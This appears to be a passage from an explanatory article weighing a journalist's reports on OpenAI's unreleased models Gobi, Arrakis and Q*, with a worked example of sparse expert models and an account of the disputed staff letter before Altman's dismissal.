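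Brockman and Schulman soon confirmed the news. Brockman said he was taking a sabbatical until the end of the year, his first chance to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier. Schulman wrote that he wanted to focus on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend, and return to hands-on research, as AI News (2024) reported. He said he was not leaving because of any "lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", according to Windows Central, although his move to a rival known for its interest in safety looked like another protest only three months after Leike's complaints. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, but Leike, also a senior researcher, had said the opposite when he left. Deng's reasons were unknown when Neowin published *One of OpenAI's co-founders departs; company president is taking an extended leave*. Brockman returned and was still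 OpenAI's president when Musk's lawyers asked the court in 2026 to remove him.

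## What did he report about OpenAI's unreleased models?

Victor reported that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two of the researchers who had resigned a few days earlier over Altman's dismissal, had built a model that could solve maths problems it had not seen before. OpenAI called it Q* (pronounced "Q-Star") internally. Earlier that autumn, he had written about Gobi, a model OpenAI was planning, and Arrakis, one it had abandoned. OpenAI released nothing to the public under any of these names, so his reports about them are harder to check than his reports about Gemini.

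### Gobi and the race to release image features

On 18 September 2023, Victor wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to offer image features widely before Google released Gemini. He added that OpenAI was working on a new multimodal model, Gobi. A newsletter, The AI Daily Brief, reprinted the post with its date.

The image features belonged to GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. At the March launch, OpenAI showed the model reading pictures but gave access to the features to only one company, Be My Eyes, which makes technology for blind people and people with low vision. Six months later, it was preparing a broader release under the name GPT-Vision, Victor wrote, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI had waited partly out of caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"* cited a New York Times report that OpenAI feared people would use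 the feature for facial recognition, and noted that OpenAI had blocked descriptions of people in the Be My Eyes app.

Victor's report about the image features proved right within a week. On 25 September OpenAI announced that paying ChatGPT users would soon be able to upload pictures and ask about them, and in November it offered image input to developers. Google announced Gemini in December, so OpenAI was first by more than two months. OpenAI kept at least one precaution by training the model to refuse to identify people from photographs. The work was probably almost finished when Victor's source spoke to him, so this was easier to predict than what he reported about Musk's laboratory.

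The claim about Gobi is much harder to test. According to The Decoder's account of the paywalled part, OpenAI was designing Gobi to be multimodal from the start but had not begun training it, and the model might become GPT-5. Google also built Gemini to be multimodal from the start, as Fortune (2023) noted when Gemini came out.

Of OpenAI's later products, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, most closely matches Gobi. OpenAI trained it as a single network on text, images and sound together, and *Why multimodal AI is the hottest thing in tech right now* describes demonstrations in which it handled video alongside audio. OpenAI would have had time to train such a model in the eight months after Victor's report. But any company trying to match Gemini would have wanted something similar, so the resemblance doesn't establish that GPT-4o was Gobi renamed. GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025. A company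 can change a model's size, purpose and name before training starts, so almost nothing OpenAI did later could have shown that Gobi never existed.

### Arrakis, the model OpenAI abandoned

A month after the Gobi story, Victor and Aaron Holmes reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch of a model called Arrakis by the middle of 2023 because it "didn't run as efficiently as the company expected", citing people with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI's engineers had begun work on Arrakis in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became a sensation. The company had already finished GPT-4 and was preparing to use it in ChatGPT, but Arrakis was meant to let it run the chatbot more cheaply.

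The planned savings depended on a partly sparse design, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process each token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. One common way to build a sparse model is to divide part of the network into blocks, called experts, and add a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

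This example uses invented numbers, not those of Arrakis. Suppose a dense model has 100 billion parameters, and each one needs about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Each token then takes about 200 billion operations. Now suppose a sparse model of the same size has 20 billion parameters that every token uses, and eight experts of 10 billion each. If the router picks two experts, a token uses 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 billion parameters and takes about 80 billion operations, 60% fewer than in the dense model.

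The saving in money is usually smaller. The company still has to keep all 100 billion parameters in its chips' memory, because the next token may need different experts. If the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, some chips sit idle while others finish. A sparse model also usually performs worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, because it uses less of its network at a time. Designers can add experts to compensate, but that takes more memory.

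OpenAI started training Arrakis in the spring of 2023 and soon found that it did not perform well enough, according to The Decoder, which attributed this to two people familiar with the project. The team spent a month adjusting the model before the company's leaders cancelled it. It remained unclear why the sparse approach had worked in early tests but not in the larger model.

Accounts of the failure differ slightly. In the article's opening, Victor and Holmes wrote that the model was not efficient enough, whereas Victor posted on X that it "failed to perform as expected during training". The Decoder attributed the cancellation to "quality issues". Inefficiency and poor quality are different problems, but both descriptions could be right because Arrakis was supposed to match GPT-4 at a lower cost. If the team could reach that quality only by using more of the network, it would have lost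 much of the saving.

The reporters also wrote that success would have shown Microsoft how fast OpenAI could produce new models, which would be valuable while the two companies finished negotiating a $10 billion deal. Microsoft announced the investment in January 2023, before training began, so OpenAI could have offered Arrakis only as a promise during the talks. According to a summary by Meyer (2023), *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project*, the failure of Arrakis disappointed "some executives" at Microsoft, though that phrase could describe as few as two people. Microsoft had reason to care, since it was putting OpenAI's models into its own products and paying to run them.

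OpenAI's next release gives the story some support. After Arrakis failed, OpenAI's researchers turned to a faster version of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's summary. On 6 November, about three weeks after the article, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, charging developers a third of GPT-4's price for input and half for output. OpenAI clearly wanted a cheaper model, but the public evidence that it first tried and failed to make one with Arrakis still comes mainly from Victor and Holmes's unnamed sources.

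Before Victor and Holmes's article, an anonymous leaker called FeltSteam had claimed that Arrakis would generate images and video, act as an autonomous agent and come out in 2024. The release date conflicts with Victor and Holmes's report that OpenAI had dropped the launch by mid-2023, and the leaker's other claims deserve little weight. Sparse models could still work despite Arrakis's failure. Google used the expert-and-router design in Gemini 1.5, which it announced in February 2024.

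### Q* and the maths problems

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, The Information reported that the company had made a technical breakthrough before it fired him. Other writers usually credit the article to Victor and Amir Efrati, though Victor tagged no colleague in his two posts summarising it.

In those posts, Victor wrote that Ilya Sutskever had made a key research advance earlier in the year. Within months, Sutskever began working on Superalignment, the team OpenAI formed in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Pachocki, Sidor and other researchers used his advance to build Q*. The advance had also made some staff worry about safeguards, but Victor did not write in the posts that they had warned the board or that their worries had led to Altman's dismissal.

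The new model was "able to solve math problems that it hadn't seen before", according to the article, as quoted in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project*. The problems were basic, and AI could already do basic maths. In March 2023 OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered 92% of questions correctly on a standard test of grade-school maths, but OpenAI had included practice questions from that test in GPT-4's training. A model can do well on familiar kinds of question and still fail on unfamiliar ones. If Q* could reliably solve new problems, its method might also work on harder ones.

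In the Understanding AI article, the journalist Timothy B. Lee looked for clues to that method in OpenAI's published research. In 2021 OpenAI released 8,500 grade-school word problems and a technique for solving them. A model generated 100 step-by-step answers to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, chose the one most likely to be right. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without a verifier. In May 2023 OpenAI reported better results on harder problems when the verifier graded every step instead of the whole answer. But to train this verifier, the company had to pay people to judge 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

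Lee guessed that Q* combined a language model with the kind of search used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which explored many possible moves and pursued the most promising ones. He also thought OpenAI might be training the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. To do this on a large scale, OpenAI would need a way to check answers without human graders. Lee thought a deeper obstacle was that most neural networks stop learning once their training ends, whereas people learn while they struggle with a problem. He doubted that Q* was the breakthrough that would lead to AGI.

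### Did researchers warn the board about Q*?

The same evening, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the directors before Altman's dismissal to warn of a discovery that might endanger humanity. Two unnamed sources told Reuters about the letter and called it one of several grievances behind the firing. Reuters could not obtain a copy, and the staff who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment. The sources did not specify the dangers it described.

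One of the people also told Reuters that Mira Murati had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held Bolton disputed this, saying that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* presented her statement as a rebuttal of the claim that the letter had led to the firing. Readers on one AI forum pointed out that Bolton had denied only that Murati confirmed the reports. An unnamed person did deny the claim, telling The Verge that no such letter had reached the directors and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

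Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that Reuters had two sources and The Verge had one. The count alone can't settle the dispute, since nobody outside the newsrooms knows whether any of these sources would have seen a letter to the board. Staff could also have written a letter that never reached the directors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) sensibly treated even the letter's existence as uncertain.

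Stronger evidence suggests that Q* had little to do with the firing. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's decision. When Toner resigned as a director a week later, she wrote that the board was "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", and the directors' later testimony concentrated on Altman's honesty. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, which is hard to explain if he thought his own discovery was too dangerous to leave with Altman. Pachocki and Sidor, who had built Q*, resigned in protest at the firing. Other researchers may have been more worried, but these three knew the work well and do not seem to have thought it had to be kept from Altman.

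Some retellings added to the confusion. Hetzner (2023) wrote at one point in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that the board had sent the letter, although Reuters had reported that the board received it. Later that month, a reporter from The Verge asked Altman about Q*, and he replied that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". BGR, in *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*, took his answer as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real. Altman came close to admitting a leak, but he did not mention a letter or any danger to humanity.

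Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information the following week that, compared with the Reuters report, "our article was a tad more circumspect". She called the result "a big deal, for sure", but the headline described it as no sign that humanity-ending AGI was coming. She also quoted a joke about the breakthrough by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was replying to a screenshot of Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing denying that Australia exists.

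In *About that OpenAI breakthrough*, Marcus admitted that one mistake by Bing revealed little about Q*. His serious objection was that apparent breakthroughs often work in one setting and fail in others. In 2019 OpenAI won wide publicity for a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, but the cube contained sensors, and the company closed its robotics division a year or two later. He mocked the Reuters report's leap from school maths to much greater powers. He wrote that he did not know enough about Q* to judge it with certainty.

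### From Q* to OpenAI's reasoning models

Within days of the first reports, two people familiar with Q* told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to maths problems, though they doubted it was impressive enough to justify existential dread. Reuters had also confirmed with multiple sources that OpenAI had merged its "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" groups into an "AI scientist" team, which was trying to improve its models' reasoning. In March 2024 Altman still declined to discuss Q*. Asked about reasoning, he said, "We haven't cracked the code yet," according to Futurism's *Star F*ckers*.

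That July, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry and previously called Q*. On 12 September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which several news outlets identified as Strawberry. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

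OpenAI's published credits for o1 strengthen Victor's account of where Q* came from. They list Pachocki and Sidor among the project's leaders, and Sutskever, who had left the company in May, among its foundational contributors. Victor had named the same three people ten months earlier. The credits do not describe each person's contribution, so they cannot confirm that a single advance by Sutskever made the rest possible.

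Lee's guess about reinforcement learning was right, but OpenAI's description of o1 does not mention an AlphaGo-style search through many branches of reasoning. Marcus was right that success at school maths did not guarantee further progress, but the progress continued. Lee had quoted Noam Brown, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2023 and later worked on o1, predicting that a general version of the search methods used in games could bring huge benefits, even if it made answers 1,000 times slower and more costly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the papers a day later over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. It is uncertain how much of that progress began with Q*, because OpenAI has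 not explained how the 2023 model worked.
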